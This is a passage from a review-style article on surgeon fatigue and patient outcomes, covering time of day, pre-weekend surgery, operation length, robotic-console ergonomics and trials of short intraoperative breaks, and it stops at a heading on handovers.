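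In the UK study, only patients whose surgery began between 10 a.m. and noon were more likely to die of cardiovascular disease than those who went first (hazard ratio 1.18, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.39). Kitchen and colleagues suggest that something about the operation or its organization at that hour may be responsible. UK heart surgeons usually do one operation in the morning and one in the afternoon, so only 8% of operations began late in the morning. These patients had the highest predicted risk and were the most likely to have had heart surgery before. Adjustment lowered the hazard ratio from 1.39 to 1.18, and a better measure of risk might have lowered it further.

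Smaller studies also found no increase in deaths after afternoon surgery. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of surgery started at different time point during the day*, studied 947 mitral valve patients and found no difference in long-term deaths, strokes or reoperations between morning, afternoon and evening surgery. *The impact of heart valve replacement surgery start time on patients* reports no difference in deaths or complications among patients with rheumatic heart disease. In *Circadian rhythm and daytime variation do not affect intraoperative bacterial sternal contamination*, a study of 354 patients, 3.7% died after morning surgery and 3.0% after afternoon surgery, although serious bleeding was more common in the morning.

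None of these studies assigned patients to a time at random, so they cannot rule out a small effect on heart muscle, but they make it very unlikely that afternoon surgery halves cardiac events. The Lyon data also suggest this, because patients operated on first had no disadvantage in heart and chest surgery, where any greater vulnerability of the heart in the morning should matter most.

### Evenings, nights and Fridays

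Kitchen and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found a higher risk of death for surgery in the evening and at night, but not at any particular time during the day. Night operations differ from daytime ones in many ways, so a tired surgeon is only one possible cause.

Halvachizadeh, Teuber and colleagues (2019), in *Does the time of day in orthopedic trauma surgery affect mortality*, analyzed 31,692 injured patients in Swiss hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 1.1% after morning surgery, 1.7% after afternoon surgery and 2.4% after surgery that began between midnight and 7 a.m. Compared with morning surgery, the adjusted odds ratios for death were 1.26 for afternoon surgery (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.59) and 1.94 for night surgery (1.07 to 3.53).

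Planned operations made up 57% of morning surgery, while most evening and night operations were emergencies. Residents and mid-level surgeons performed 79% of the night operations. The researchers adjusted for emergency status, the surgeon's experience and the patient's general health, but not for the severity of injuries, which the database did not record. Only 550 operations took place at night, so the night death rate of 2.4% represents about 13 deaths, compared with six at the morning rate. The researchers also excluded almost four-fifths of the patients in the database because their records had no start time.

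General complications, such as lung, heart or kidney trouble, were more common after afternoon and night surgery. Complications from the surgery itself, such as bleeding, infection or a badly aligned fracture, did not differ significantly, although the estimate for damage during night operations was high and very uncertain (odds ratio 2.18, confidence interval 0.91 to 5.18). A surgeon's fatigue should mainly affect surgical complications, while serious injuries and poor health would cause more general ones.

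*After-hours hip fracture surgery* covers a much larger group, 98,607 patients in a Norwegian register, nearly all of whom needed surgery soon. It reports complications during 2.9% of operations, whether by day, in the evening or at night. Surgeons reported these complications themselves, so they may have missed or left out some. *Night-time versus daytime surgical outcomes in chronic subdural hematomas*, a later analysis of a trial in patients with bleeding around the brain, reports that 94% of those treated at night recovered well, compared with 86% of those treated by day. That comparison is unadjusted and includes fewer than 100 night operations.

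Staffing can affect outcomes even when the operation takes place in ordinary hours. *Postoperative Outcomes Following Preweekend Surgery* (Ranganathan, Riveros and colleagues, 2025) compared 429,691 patients in Ontario who had one of 25 common procedures on either the last working day before a weekend or the first working day after it. Within 30 days, 8.49% of those who had surgery before the weekend died, had a complication or returned to hospital, compared with 8.13% of those who had it after. The difference of 0.36 percentage points (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.49) is about one more patient in 280.

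Surgeons may be more tired on Friday than on Monday, but the study had no data on their hours or sleep. Surgeons who operated on Fridays were less experienced, with a median of 14 years in practice against 17, and the effect shrank when the researchers adjusted for doctors' characteristics. Patients who have surgery on Friday also spend their first days of recovery over the weekend, when hospitals have fewer doctors and nurses, who may be slower to notice a complication. Ranganathan and colleagues cite research in which patients who had surgery before a weekend were less likely to get out of bed or have a urinary catheter removed on schedule.

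A meta-analysis of more than eight million patients found that the odds of death after planned surgery were 12% higher on Thursday and 24% higher on Friday than on Monday. Tiredness that builds up over the week could explain this increase, but so could weekend staffing, because patients who have surgery late in the week are still recovering when the weekend begins.

Urgent operations in Ontario at first showed the reverse, with slightly better results before the weekend (odds ratio 0.96). Some patients who reached hospital just before or during the weekend had to wait until it was over, and their condition could worsen in the meantime. These delays made Monday's urgent surgery look more dangerous, regardless of the surgeons' condition. When the researchers excluded the delayed patients, Friday's patients again did worse, at 8.24% against 7.91%.

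## Operation length and complications

Surgeons can also tire during a single operation, whatever the hour or day. Patients tend to have more complications after long operations, but this can happen for several reasons, and most studies of operating time cannot separate the surgeon's fatigue from the others.

### How risk rises with operating time

*Prolonged operative duration is associated with complications* (Cheng, Clymer and colleagues, 2018) pooled 66 observational studies from many surgical specialties. Complications became 14% more likely with every extra 30 minutes of operating, which compounds to about 30% an hour. Complications were roughly twice as likely in operations that exceeded thresholds of two hours or more.

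Later studies of single procedures mostly find more complications in longer operations, but they differ on the size of the increase. In *Increased operative time is an independent risk factor for surgical complications*, which covers knee ligament repair in young patients, the odds of a complication rose by 19% with each extra 15 minutes. *Low short-term complication rates following acromioclavicular joint surgery* reports complications in 2.3% of shoulder operations that took less than 148 minutes and 5.8% of longer ones. The researchers chose that cut-off by searching their own data for the best one, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

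Longer operations do not always carry a higher risk of complications. *Risk of complications with prolonged operative time in morbidly obese patients* found no significantly higher risk of infection or of a blood clot in the lung with longer operations among some 34,000 very obese patients having a knee replaced. The surgical method can also matter more than the length of the operation. *Do prolonged operative times obviate the benefits associated with minimally invasive colectomy?* found that patients whose keyhole bowel operations were among the slowest quarter still had fewer complications than patients who had open surgery of average length.

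In *Impact of Operating Room Efficiencies on Patient Outcomes*, Patel, El Moheb and colleagues (2025) analyzed 29,206 coronary bypass operations at 17 hospitals between 2011 and 2023. In this operation, the surgeon sews new vessels around blocked arteries of the heart, usually while a heart-lung machine keeps the patient alive. The median time from incision to closure was 235 minutes. The patient spent another 72 minutes in the room before the incision and after closure.

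| 15 more minutes of | Odds ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio for any complication (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, from incision to closure | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.16) | 1.03 (1.02 to 1.04) |
| Time in the room with nobody operating | 1.13 (1.02 to 1.24) | 1.03 (1.02 to 1.04) |
| Time on the heart-lung machine | 1.27 (1.13 to 1.42) | 1.11 (1.08 to 1.13) |

*Adjusted results from the study by Patel and colleagues.*

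If 2% of patients died, an odds ratio of 1.09 would raise the death rate to about 2.2%, or one more death in roughly 570 operations. An extra hour would raise the odds of death by about 41%.

The second row is the most useful for judging fatigue because it covers time when nobody is operating, which cannot tire surgeons through operating. Yet 15 minutes of that time was associated with at least as large a rise in deaths as 15 minutes of surgery. The two kinds of time were only weakly correlated, so non-operating time is not simply a stand-in for operating time. Frail patients take longer to put to sleep and connect to monitors, and staff may keep an unstable patient in the room after closure to watch for bleeding. The same hidden differences between patients could account for much or all of the 1.09.

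Patel and colleagues adjusted for each patient's predicted risk, for blood transfusion during surgery and for time on the heart-lung machine. They allowed for differences between hospitals but not between surgeons. They acknowledge that their data do not show why any operation ran long, so their conclusion that greater efficiency "will result in better patient outcomes" is too strong.

### Why long operations go badly

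Difficult cases take longer and go wrong more often. In *Impact of different hysterectomy techniques on postoperative clinical and sexual outcomes*, the odds of a complication rose by 2% for each extra minute of operating time, which compounds to about 80% over half an hour. Half an hour of tiredness could hardly cause an increase that large, and the researchers treat operating time as a marker of a difficult operation. Few studies measure difficulty well enough to adjust for it. Li (2026), in *Exposure-based stratification of postoperative complications in major cardiac surgical procedures*, linked longer heart operations to complications, but had only 23 patients with complications and no data on urgency or the standard risk scores.

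A complication that happens during surgery can also lengthen the operation. This is reverse causation: the bad event produces the long operating time.

A longer operation may harm patients even if the surgeon doesn't tire. *Impact of operation duration on short-term and long-term prognosis*, a study of bowel cancer surgery, suggests that a longer operation exposes the patient to more bacteria as the protection from preventive antibiotics weakens, and makes blood more likely to pool and clot. Longer anesthesia could add to these risks.

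Slower surgeons may be less skilled. Rottenstreich, Sela and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonged operative time of repeat cesarean is a risk marker*, therefore counted a cesarean as prolonged only if it took longer than 90% of the same surgeon's others. These prolonged operations were still associated with complications in the mother. This rules out a simple difference between fast and slow surgeons as the explanation, but each surgeon's longest operations are likely to be the most difficult or the ones in which the patient bled.

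Long operations also give staff more opportunities to make mistakes and are more likely to involve a change of staff. Mochida, Chaki and Yamakage (2025), in *Incidence and risk factors for nursing‐related intraoperative incidents*, examined 37,265 operations at a Japanese hospital for lost gauze, needles, instruments and tissue specimens. Staff lost these items in 0.10% of operations under two hours and 0.44% of longer ones (adjusted odds ratio 4.0, confidence interval 2.4 to 6.9). The researchers suggest scheduled breaks to keep staff alert, but they counted incidents per operation, not per hour. If the short operations lasted one hour on average and the long ones a little over four, staff lost items at the same hourly rate in both, and there was no decline in attention for breaks to prevent.

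Finally, the surgeon may tire and make more errors late in the operation. Studies of operation length often list fatigue as a possible explanation, but the other explanations would produce the same association between length and complications without it.

### How bleeding alone can produce the association

Suppose surgeons perform 1,000 gallbladder removals and stay equally alert throughout every one. An operation normally takes an hour. In 50 of the operations, a vessel bleeds and the surgeon needs another hour to control it. In 150 others, the operation takes an extra hour for a harmless reason, such as a broken camera. Of the patients who bled, 30% later have a complication, compared with 6% of all the other patients.

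There are then 24 complications among the 200 long operations, a rate of 12%, with 15 among the 50 patients who bled and 9 among the 150 who had a harmless delay. There are 48 among the 800 short operations, a rate of 6%. Complications are twice as common after long operations, about the same ratio that Cheng and colleagues found, although neither fatigue nor time itself has contributed to them. Patients with harmless delays have the same 6% rate as those whose operations were short.

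Bleeding prolongs surgery and can itself lead to complications, so it can link longer operations to worse outcomes. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and the type of operation would not remove this link if the bleeding was unpredictable. Adjusting for transfusion, as Patel and colleagues did, helps only with bleeding severe enough to need one. In *Continuous Relationship of Operative Duration with Risk of Adverse Perioperative Outcomes*, a study of 12,392 keyhole operations for lung cancer, transfusion was one of six problems that became much more common once the operation passed 90 minutes. The researchers present finishing within 90 minutes as a way to reduce these problems, but part of the pattern would remain however efficiently the team worked, because bleeding both prolongs surgery and leads to transfusion.

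The example also shows why any effect of fatigue on complications would be hard to detect. After an hour spent controlling bleeding, the surgeon is probably more tired, but the patient was already at higher risk before that hour began.

### Time beyond what was expected

Operating time is a poor measure of fatigue, but studies of real operations have few better ones. Reijmerink and colleagues found that none of the 110 studies of real surgery in their review measured fatigue directly, and 86 inferred it from the time of day. Of the 110, 39 found worse outcomes with fatigue, 53 found no clear effect, and the rest found better or mixed outcomes.

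Studies could be improved if they predicted how long each operation should take, based on the patient, procedure and surgeon, and then examined the time beyond that prediction. This removes the effect of foreseeable difficulty. Rottenstreich and colleagues used a simple version, comparing each operation with the surgeon's usual time. However, surprises such as bleeding account for a larger share of the extra time than of the total time, so their effects are still hard to separate from those of fatigue.

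Delays that the patient did not cause, such as a sterilizer fault that holds up the surgeon for 40 minutes mid-operation, would be more informative. Comparing these patients with those whose operations were not delayed would show the effect of the extra time, but it would not separate the surgeon's fatigue from the effects of longer anesthesia and a longer wait with an open wound.

Studying the effect of a surgeon's earlier operations that day also avoids reverse causation, because a patient cannot have lengthened an operation that came before their own. The Lyon study of first and later operations took this approach, but the order in which surgeons scheduled their patients could have hidden any effect of fatigue.

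### Errors on video

Researchers can use video to study when errors occur during an operation, which complications recorded 30 days later do not show. In observational clinical human reliability analysis, trained raters divide a recorded operation into steps and log each error, its type and its consequences. If errors become more frequent as the hours pass while the difficulty stays the same, fatigue is a likely cause.

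For *Assessment of 3-Dimensional vs 2-Dimensional Imaging and Technical Performance*, researchers filmed 50 stomach bypass operations from just after the patient's breathing tube was inserted until just before it was removed. Wall cameras recorded the room, and the keyhole camera recorded the inside of the abdomen. Raters then looked for errors without knowing whether the surgeon had used a 2D or 3D screen. A study of fatigue could similarly give raters short clips in random order, so that they did not know how far into the operation each clip came.

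Published error counts differ between steps of an operation, with no clear link to elapsed time. *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors*, a randomized trial of three-dimensional screens in gallbladder removal, reported 92 errors in 99 videos. The three phases of the operation had 39, 25 and 27 errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Operations on the most difficult gallbladders averaged 1.78 errors, compared with 0.75 for the easiest. The videos averaged only 22 minutes, which is too short to test whether surgeons tire.

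In *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, eight surgeons and trainees assessed videos of nine laparoscopic gallbladder removals and identified 550 errors. More than half occurred during the dissection that exposes the gallbladder's duct and artery, before the surgeon clips them and frees the gallbladder from the liver. The severity of the inflammation explained about 58% of the variation in error counts, and operating time explained 28%.

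*Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* found that errors were more frequent in the pelvic steps than in the abdominal steps of 20 keyhole operations for rectal cancer. This comparison cannot separate the effects of fatigue and anatomy, because surgeons usually do the pelvic part later and the pelvis is also narrower and harder to work in. There were also more errors on the right side of the pelvis than on the left, which suggests that anatomy matters a great deal.

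Such a study would also need to record many errors. If fatigue raised the error rate by 20% in the second half of an operation, and both halves were otherwise equally difficult, detecting the rise with 80% power would take about 950 errors. The screen trial found about one error per operation, so at that rate the study would need about 950 operations. The assessors of the nine gallbladder videos each found nearly eight errors per operation, and at that rate about 125 operations would be enough. The gap between the two rates shows how much the count depends on what raters regard as an error, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

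### The same step, early and late

The most direct test of fatigue is to compare the same step early and late in an operation. In a bypass operation, for example, researchers could compare the first and last of several similar joins between vessels. However, the surgeon chooses the order and may join the most awkward vessel first or last. Researchers could randomize the order where anatomy allows. They could also compare the same final step after long and short earlier stages, but a long earlier stage often indicates a difficult case.

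A simulator makes it easy to compare performance over time because the task never gets harder. Wong and Crowe (2024), in *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery*, describe an experiment by Cumpanas's group in which 15 surgeons did exercises on a robotic simulator. Their performance was significantly worse after two hours and kept declining until the exercises ended, four hours later by Wong and Crowe's account. Practice would have improved the later scores, so the decline is probably real. But the surgeons had no patient to keep them motivated, and hours of repeated exercises are more monotonous than an operation. The experiment shows that skill can decline with time on task, but the rate may be different in the operating room.

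Wong and Crowe also write that fatigue typically sets in as an operation approaches four hours, citing a 2006 paper on ailments among keyhole surgeons. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a later review, repeats both the two-hour and four-hour figures without adding new evidence. Neither figure is a tested limit for real operations.

### Attention during very long operations

In *Examining workload variations among different surgical team roles, specialties, and techniques*, surgeons and their teams rated longer operations as more mentally and physically demanding. Length explained only about 9% of the variation in mental demand and 16% in physical demand. Harder operations would also produce higher ratings whether or not attention had declined.

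Khalil, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of High Complexity Total Pelvic Exenteration on Surgeon Fatigue*, tested the attention of two surgeons in Leeds, England, during 24 operations to remove most of the pelvic organs along with bone, major vessels or nerves. The operations lasted between 9.7 and 14.6 hours. The surgeons took the d2 test, a crossing-out test that researchers have also used on surgeons after night shifts, before the operation and again after the dissection, which is the most demanding stage. Khalil and colleagues describe research that monitors surgeons' fatigue as scarce, and believe theirs is the first such study of this operation.

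The surgeons' error rates were lower on the second test, by 1.6 percentage points for one and 1.1 for the other, but neither change was statistically significant. Their heart rates rose during dissection, averaging 108 beats a minute for one surgeon, against 65 at rest, and 83 for the other, against 52. For the surgeon with the higher rate, the rise was significantly smaller when the two operated together than with a junior trainee. The researchers conclude that the operations did not harm the surgeons' concentration.

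The data are too few to support that conclusion. On some operating days the surgeons could not complete the tests, and the published statistics are consistent with each surgeon taking only three tests before dissection and three after. With so few tests, even a large loss of attention would usually go undetected. The missing tests may also have come from the hardest days. Practice improves d2 scores, as the studies of night shifts showed, and Khalil and colleagues accept that it may explain the better second results.

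A surgeon has to step away from the patient to fill in a paper test, and that pause may restore attention, as pauses did in Mackworth's experiments. The second test also came before the surgeons formed new outlets for urine and stool and closed the wound, so it did not measure their attention in the final hours.

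## Physical strain and short breaks

Long operations strain surgeons' muscles as well as their attention. Researchers have compared the physical strain of keyhole surgery with that of operating from a robotic console, and have tested whether short breaks during operations reduce fatigue.

### Standing at the table, sitting at the console

In laparoscopy, the surgeon stands and holds long, rigid instruments that pivot where they enter the abdomen. The arms stay raised and away from the body, sometimes in one position for many minutes. One foot often rests on a pedal, which puts the body's weight on the other leg and twists the trunk. *A systematic review of ergonomic and muscular strain in surgeons* (Cooper, Lau and Mohan, 2025) cites earlier work in which nearly 74% of laparoscopic surgeons had symptoms of a musculoskeletal disorder.

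At the usual robotic console, the surgeon looks down into a fixed viewer and sits with their forearms on a padded rest, which carries much of the arms' weight. A clutch disconnects the handles from the instruments, so the surgeon can move their hands back to a comfortable position without moving anything inside the patient. The head and trunk have less freedom, because the surgeon can see the operation only by leaning into the viewer.

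### Measures of strain

The most direct measure of physical strain is electromyography, in which electrodes on the skin record the electrical activity of the muscle beneath. The surgeon first tenses each muscle as hard as possible, and researchers express the readings during the operation as a percentage of that maximum. They often report the static load, the level below which muscle activity seldom drops. Even a light load can cause pain if the muscle never rests. According to *Ergonomic interventions to reduce upper limb musculoskeletal pain during robotic surgery*, a 2024 review, studies have linked more than four minutes of unbroken low-level activity to muscle pain.

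Posture scores need only an observer, who in the Rapid Entire Body Assessment scores the angles of the neck, trunk, legs, arms and wrists. The total gives a level of risk. The similar Rapid Upper Limb Assessment concentrates on the arms. In one of the studies in Cooper's review, two assessors scored a surgeon who was reattaching ureters, the tubes from the kidneys to the bladder. They rated the risk as medium at the console and very high in laparoscopy, where the surgeon's neck and wrists were twisted and the upper arms were raised by 20 to 45 degrees. They scored only the two hardest steps, so the result does not show how long the surgeon held those positions.

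Researchers can also ask surgeons to rate their exertion in each of seven body parts on the ten-point Borg CR10 scale every 30 or 60 minutes. These ratings cover the whole operation, but a surgeon who likes the robot may under-report exertion when using it.

### Where the strain goes

Cooper and colleagues reviewed 16 studies with 535 robotic and 530 laparoscopic operations. Of the 508 surgeons in these studies, 403 took part only by answering questionnaires in two surveys. Three of the other studies followed a single surgeon each.

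| Body region | Less strain at the console | More strain at the console |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulders and upper arms | Static load on neck and shoulder muscles 33% to 61% lower (12 surgeons); biceps, triceps and deltoid less active (1 surgeon) | Shoulder muscles more active (16 surgeons, mixed operations) |
| Trapezius, from neck to upper back | Less active in hysterectomies (5 surgeons) | Left side more active in bowel surgery (13 surgeons) |
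| Forearms and hands | Grip strength held up after two hours but fell in laparoscopy (1 surgeon) | Muscles that extend the wrist more active (5 surgeons) |
| Lower back | None | Muscles more active on the dominant side (12 surgeons); more exertion throughout kidney operations (5 surgeons) |
| Legs | Less exertion (12 surgeons) | None |

*Selected findings from the review by Cooper and colleagues.*

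The console most consistently relieves the arms and shoulders. The main exception is the study of 16 surgeons, which compared 18 laparoscopic operations with 10 robotic ones of several kinds, so the difference may reflect the operations rather than the equipment. *Save our surgeons (SOS)* (Krämer, Neis and colleagues, 2022) has a better design, in which five gynecologists each performed four laparoscopic and four robotic hysterectomies. Their trapezius muscles worked less at the console, but the muscles that extend the wrist worked more.

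The lower back usually benefits least from robotic surgery. In a study of 24 surgeons and 170 operations, discomfort grew in all seven body parts during laparoscopy, but only in the back during robotic surgery. In *Comparative Study of Ergonomics in Conventional and Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery*, researchers found that surgeons bent their backs more at the console, though usually by less than 15 degrees, which they did not consider very harmful. They also noted that the console and its armrests move up and down together. A surgeon who sets the armrests to suit the elbows may have the viewer at the wrong height for the neck.

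Cooper and colleagues also list the fingers among the body regions that work hardest in robotic surgery, but there is little evidence for this. In the study of 12 surgeons doing hysterectomies, the surgeons' fingers felt less tired at the console. The exertion scale covers seven body parts but not the eyes, so most of these comparisons could not have detected eye strain from the viewer.

Robotic operations may also last longer, which would offset some of the reduction in muscle strain. *The Use of Wearable Systems for Assessing Work-Related Risks*, a review of body-worn sensors, describes 20 surgeons and trainees whose muscles worked less hard in robotic surgery than in laparoscopic surgery. Their 29 robotic operations averaged 177 minutes, compared with 112 minutes for their 48 laparoscopic operations. If a muscle works a third less hard but for 58% longer, its total load is about the same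 (0.67 × 1.58 ≈ 1.06).

Nearly all the studies in Cooper's review that name a robot used the da Vinci S, Si or Xi, which have enclosed viewers. Some newer consoles are open, so the surgeon sits upright and watches a screen. This should spare the neck, but it may tire the eyes in other ways. In *Ergonomic evaluation of the Senhance® robotic system in minimally invasive gynecologic procedures*, Krämer, Andress and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, which lets the surgeon zoom and select functions by eye movement. They compared 11 robotic with 12 laparoscopic operations and checked for eye and neck strain, but only two surgeons took part, too few to settle whether open consoles are better for surgeons in general.

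A robotic console that spares a surgeon's shoulders may still leave the surgeon mentally tired. In *Surgical Stress*, researchers recorded muscle activity and brain waves during real operations. Laparoscopy demanded more of the shoulders, neck and lower back, but brain-wave signs of mental demand were higher at the console. However, three surgeons in Cooper's review rated robotic gallbladder removal as less mentally tiring than laparoscopic removal through a single cut, an awkward technique in which the instruments crowd one another.

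### Five-minute breaks

Breaks can relieve physical strain in either kind of surgery. In *Impact of Intraoperative Ergonomic Microbreaks on Surgeons' Well‐Being and Performance*, Heierli, Grass and colleagues (2026) found ten trials of breaks lasting up to five minutes, with a total of 284 participants. In most of these trials, a microbreak was a pause of a minute or two in which the surgeon stretched without leaving the sterile field.

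Engelmann's group at Hannover Medical School in Germany ran the trial with the longest breaks. In 51 complex laparoscopic operations on children, a research fellow drew a sealed envelope just before the first incision to assign the surgeon either to work straight through or to take a five-minute break after every 25 minutes. During each break, the team let out the gas that holds the abdomen open. Assistants collected saliva through a straw behind the surgeon's mask while the surgeon kept watching the screen, so that researchers could measure stress hormones.

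From about an hour into the operation, cortisol was 22% higher in surgeons who worked without breaks than in those who took them. In their summary, the researchers report this as a 22% reduction with breaks, but the same figures give 18%. With about 25 operations in each group, cortisol levels varied too much for a simple comparison of the two averages to reach statistical significance, so the reported significance depends on the details of the analysis.

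Surgeons who took breaks also had fewer sudden difficulties, 64 compared with 91 without breaks. The researchers counted a difficulty when the surgeon's heart rate jumped during bleeding, a loss of view, or trouble with a movement such as tying a knot. A calmer surgeon could face the same bleeding without a jump in heart rate, so the count partly measures stress.

After the researchers adjusted for complexity, operations averaged 176 minutes with breaks and 180 without. Since the breaks took about 25 minutes, the surgeons seem to have done the same work in about 150 minutes. They may have worked faster when rested, or used the breaks to plan. But operating times varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 31 minutes shorter with breaks to 23 minutes longer, so the trial cannot rule out a delay nearly as long as the breaks.

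Before and after each operation, the surgeons took a three-minute crossing-out test similar to the d2. Their scores fell after operations without breaks and held steady after operations with them, a statistically significant difference. Errors also rose less with breaks, though not quite significantly (p = 0.052). Practice could have improved the second score, but it would have done so in both groups, so this is better evidence about attention than the tests in the Leeds operations. However, the study included only seven surgeons, one of whom performed nearly half the operations.

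The breaks caused no visible harm to the patients. *Work Breaks during Minimally Invasive Surgery in Children* (2012), a second report on the trial, found similar blood gases and temperatures in both groups. Infants under a year old produced more urine when their surgeons took breaks. That benefit probably came from releasing the gas, which presses on the kidneys, so a break with the gas left in would not provide it. Each group had two complications after surgery, far too few to show whether breaks prevent them.

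### Shorter pauses and stretching

Much shorter pauses may be enough to rest the muscles. Dorion and Darveau, two surgeons in Quebec, tested 16 surgeons before any surgery, after an operation of at least two hours, and after the same kind of operation with a 20-second pause every 20 minutes. According to The Hospitalist's *Micropauses During Surgery Lessen Fatigue, Boost Accuracy*, the surgeons stepped back from the table during each pause and stretched their necks and shoulders. The pauses took less than two minutes of a two-hour operation.

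After each operation, the surgeons held a 2.5-kilogram weight at arm's length for as long as they could. They held it for about a third less time after operations without pauses. They also guided a pair of scissors around a star-shaped track, and The Hospitalist reports that they made seven times as many errors without pauses. Becker's ASC's *Micropauses may prevent surgeon fatigue* gives averages of 7.7 errors without pauses and 1.7 with them, or about 4.5 times as many. The sevenfold figure may be a comparison with the test before surgery. Either would be a very large effect for such a short rest. The surgeons knew when they had paused, which may have affected their results, and practice would have helped them on the star if the operation with pauses usually came second.

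Other researchers have not reproduced the gain in accuracy. Heierli and colleagues found three trials that tested dexterity straight after surgery, and only Dorion and Darveau's showed an improvement. Komorowski's group tested surgeons with a smartphone game after short laparoscopic operations and found that pauses had no effect. Kromberg's group found no effect on performance or well-being in appendix removals. These operations are usually short, so the surgeons may not have been tired enough for pauses to help.

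The largest trials tested stretching. In *Intraoperative "Micro Breaks" With Targeted Stretching Enhance Surgeon Physical Function* (Park, Zahiri and colleagues, 2017), 66 surgeons and operating room staff at four centers rated their pain on an ordinary operating day and on a day with guided stretches of 1.5 to 2 minutes every 20 to 40 minutes. With the stretches, they reported less pain after operations in the neck, shoulders, back, hands, knees and ankles, equally in open and laparoscopic surgery. The operations took no longer. Afterwards, 57% of the surgeons thought their physical performance had improved, and 38% thought their focus had.

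The participants did 193 procedures on the ordinary days and 148 on the stretching days, 23% fewer. A lighter day could reduce aches, although the researchers also rated pain around each operation. Hallbeck's group, which included several of the same researchers, reported on 56 attending surgeons at four centers who also had their ordinary day first. Shoulder discomfort fell, and 88% of the surgeons reported that their focus had improved or not changed. If the two papers describe largely the same surgeons, about half noticed no change in focus and about one in eight found it worse.

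Trials with stricter controls give less reason to think that breaks help. Luger and Bonsch's group in Germany had surgeons perform simulated laparoscopy with stretching breaks, with resting breaks, and with no breaks. In *Intraoperative active and passive breaks during minimally invasive surgery* (2023), muscles seemed to tire slightly less with breaks, but the difference could have been due to chance, and breaks had no detectable effect on posture, muscle activity or heart rate. In *Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures* (2024), Heierli and colleagues measured discomfort, performance and workload in 21 surgeons and also found no improvement. They suggest that a simulator may be less strenuous than real surgery. Surgeons in real operations may also have given better ratings partly because they expected breaks to help.

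*Addressing mental and physical fatigue in major abdominal surgery*, a 2025 study from Basingstoke, England, compared 20 operations without breaks with 21 that included breaks for stretching and drinking. The median length was seven hours and was similar in both groups. Staff felt less distracted after the breaks began, with the average rating falling from 3.5 to 2.7. However, their rating of the operations' complexity fell by more, from 5.4 to 4.4. Breaks are unlikely to make an operation less complex, so the later cases may have been easier, or staff may have rated everything more favourably.

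Heierli and colleagues reviewed ten trials and report that short breaks reduced pain, discomfort or workload in five of the eight that measured them. They judged the risk of bias to be high or serious for 16 of 26 outcomes, mainly because surgeons know whether they have had a break. None of the trials was designed to test whether breaks reduced patients' complications. The evidence therefore supports short breaks for surgeons' comfort, and one small trial provides some evidence that they help concentration.

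### Interrupting an operation

Breaks in the Hannover trial came at set times, so they could fall at a bad moment. On a ten-point scale, surgeons rated the most disturbing break 6.4 and the most welcome one 5.1, although that difference could be due to chance. Their overall approval of the scheme averaged 5.9.

There is some reason to worry that breaks disrupt an operation. *The Flush Model* (Laulan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which distractions, interruptions and equipment failures took up 22% of operating time and were associated with surgical errors and infections. Difficult operations may attract more interruptions, so the association does not show that interruptions caused the harm. Interruptions also come from outside, often while the surgeon is concentrating on something else, whereas a surgeon can plan a break between steps, once the bleeding is under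 control. *The Surgical Teams’ Perception of the Effects of a Routine Intraoperative Pause* (Erestam) describes a Swedish bowel surgery unit that made pauses routine but let the surgeon leave only if the patient was fully stable.

Surgeons who choose when to take a break may never take one. Dorion and Darveau warned that if surgeons decide for themselves, "breaks will become too few and too far apart." Heierli and colleagues note two trials in which surgeons tended to forget their breaks and relied on the team to remind them.

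Surgeons can use both a timer and their own judgment to schedule breaks. In the summer of 2023, researchers at Mayo Clinic in Florida had 15 surgeons take 70-second stretch breaks. In one operation an alarm sounded every 45 minutes, and in another the surgeons chose a moment between 30 and 60 minutes after the last stretch. They skipped 7 of 47 stretches with the alarm and 3 of 47 when they chose the moment, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight surgeons preferred one method and seven preferred the other. In a survey two months later, only six of the 14 surgeons who responded had used the stretch again, and most of the others said they had forgotten. Norasi, Zoaktafi and colleagues, in *Comparing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Two Intraoperative Break Scheduling Strategies*, also concluded that breaks need to fit suitable moments in the operation.

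A surgeon at a robotic console is outside the sterile area and can stand up, stretch or drink without scrubbing again. But Mayo Clinic's *OR-Stretch FAQ* says its guided stretch is harder to use in robotic surgery. To stretch, the surgeon has to take both hands off the controls and lose sight of the operation, so a robotic break needs a safe stopping point as much as a laparoscopic one does.

### From muscles to attention

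Relieving sore muscles could help attention indirectly, because pain is distracting. It cannot replace lost sleep, so a post-call surgeon who stretches every half hour may ache less but still have lapses in attention. Rest from mental effort is a more direct remedy for active fatigue, and the Hannover test scores suggest it works. However, *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* cites a review in which mental performance improved only with breaks of about one to two minutes, so a 20-second pause might rest the shoulders without restoring concentration.

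Passive fatigue, which comes from having little to do, is a different problem. Laulan and colleagues compare mental fatigue to water filling a tank, with effort as the inflow and breaks as the drain. They offer the model as a way of thinking about fatigue and have no data of their own to test it. Under this model, a quiet stretch of an operation should tire a surgeon slowly, because it takes little effort. But Mackworth's watchers also had little to do, and they began to miss signals within half an hour.

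A telephone call revived those watchers as well as a rest did, which suggests that a change of activity can be enough. Stretching might therefore help a surgeon who is watching, but for a different reason than it helps one who is sewing. None of the trials of breaks tested this, since their surgeons were operating and took any attention tests after the operation. When an operating surgeon takes a break, the work stops, but during an autonomous phase a robot could carry on unwatched unless it also paused or a colleague took over the monitoring.

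## Replacing a surgeon or anesthesiologist during an operation

A clinician returns to the same patient after a break, but in a handover a colleague takes over, sometimes for the rest of the operation. The newcomer is usually more alert, but knows about earlier events, such as a fall in blood pressure after a certain drug or the surgeon's discovery of a fragile vessel, only if the departing clinician remembers to mention them. Whether the handover helps the patient depends on how tired the first clinician is and how much information the second one misses. Most of the evidence concerns anesthesiologists, who often work in shifts and can leave an operation more easily than surgeons can.

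### Complete handovers in Ontario

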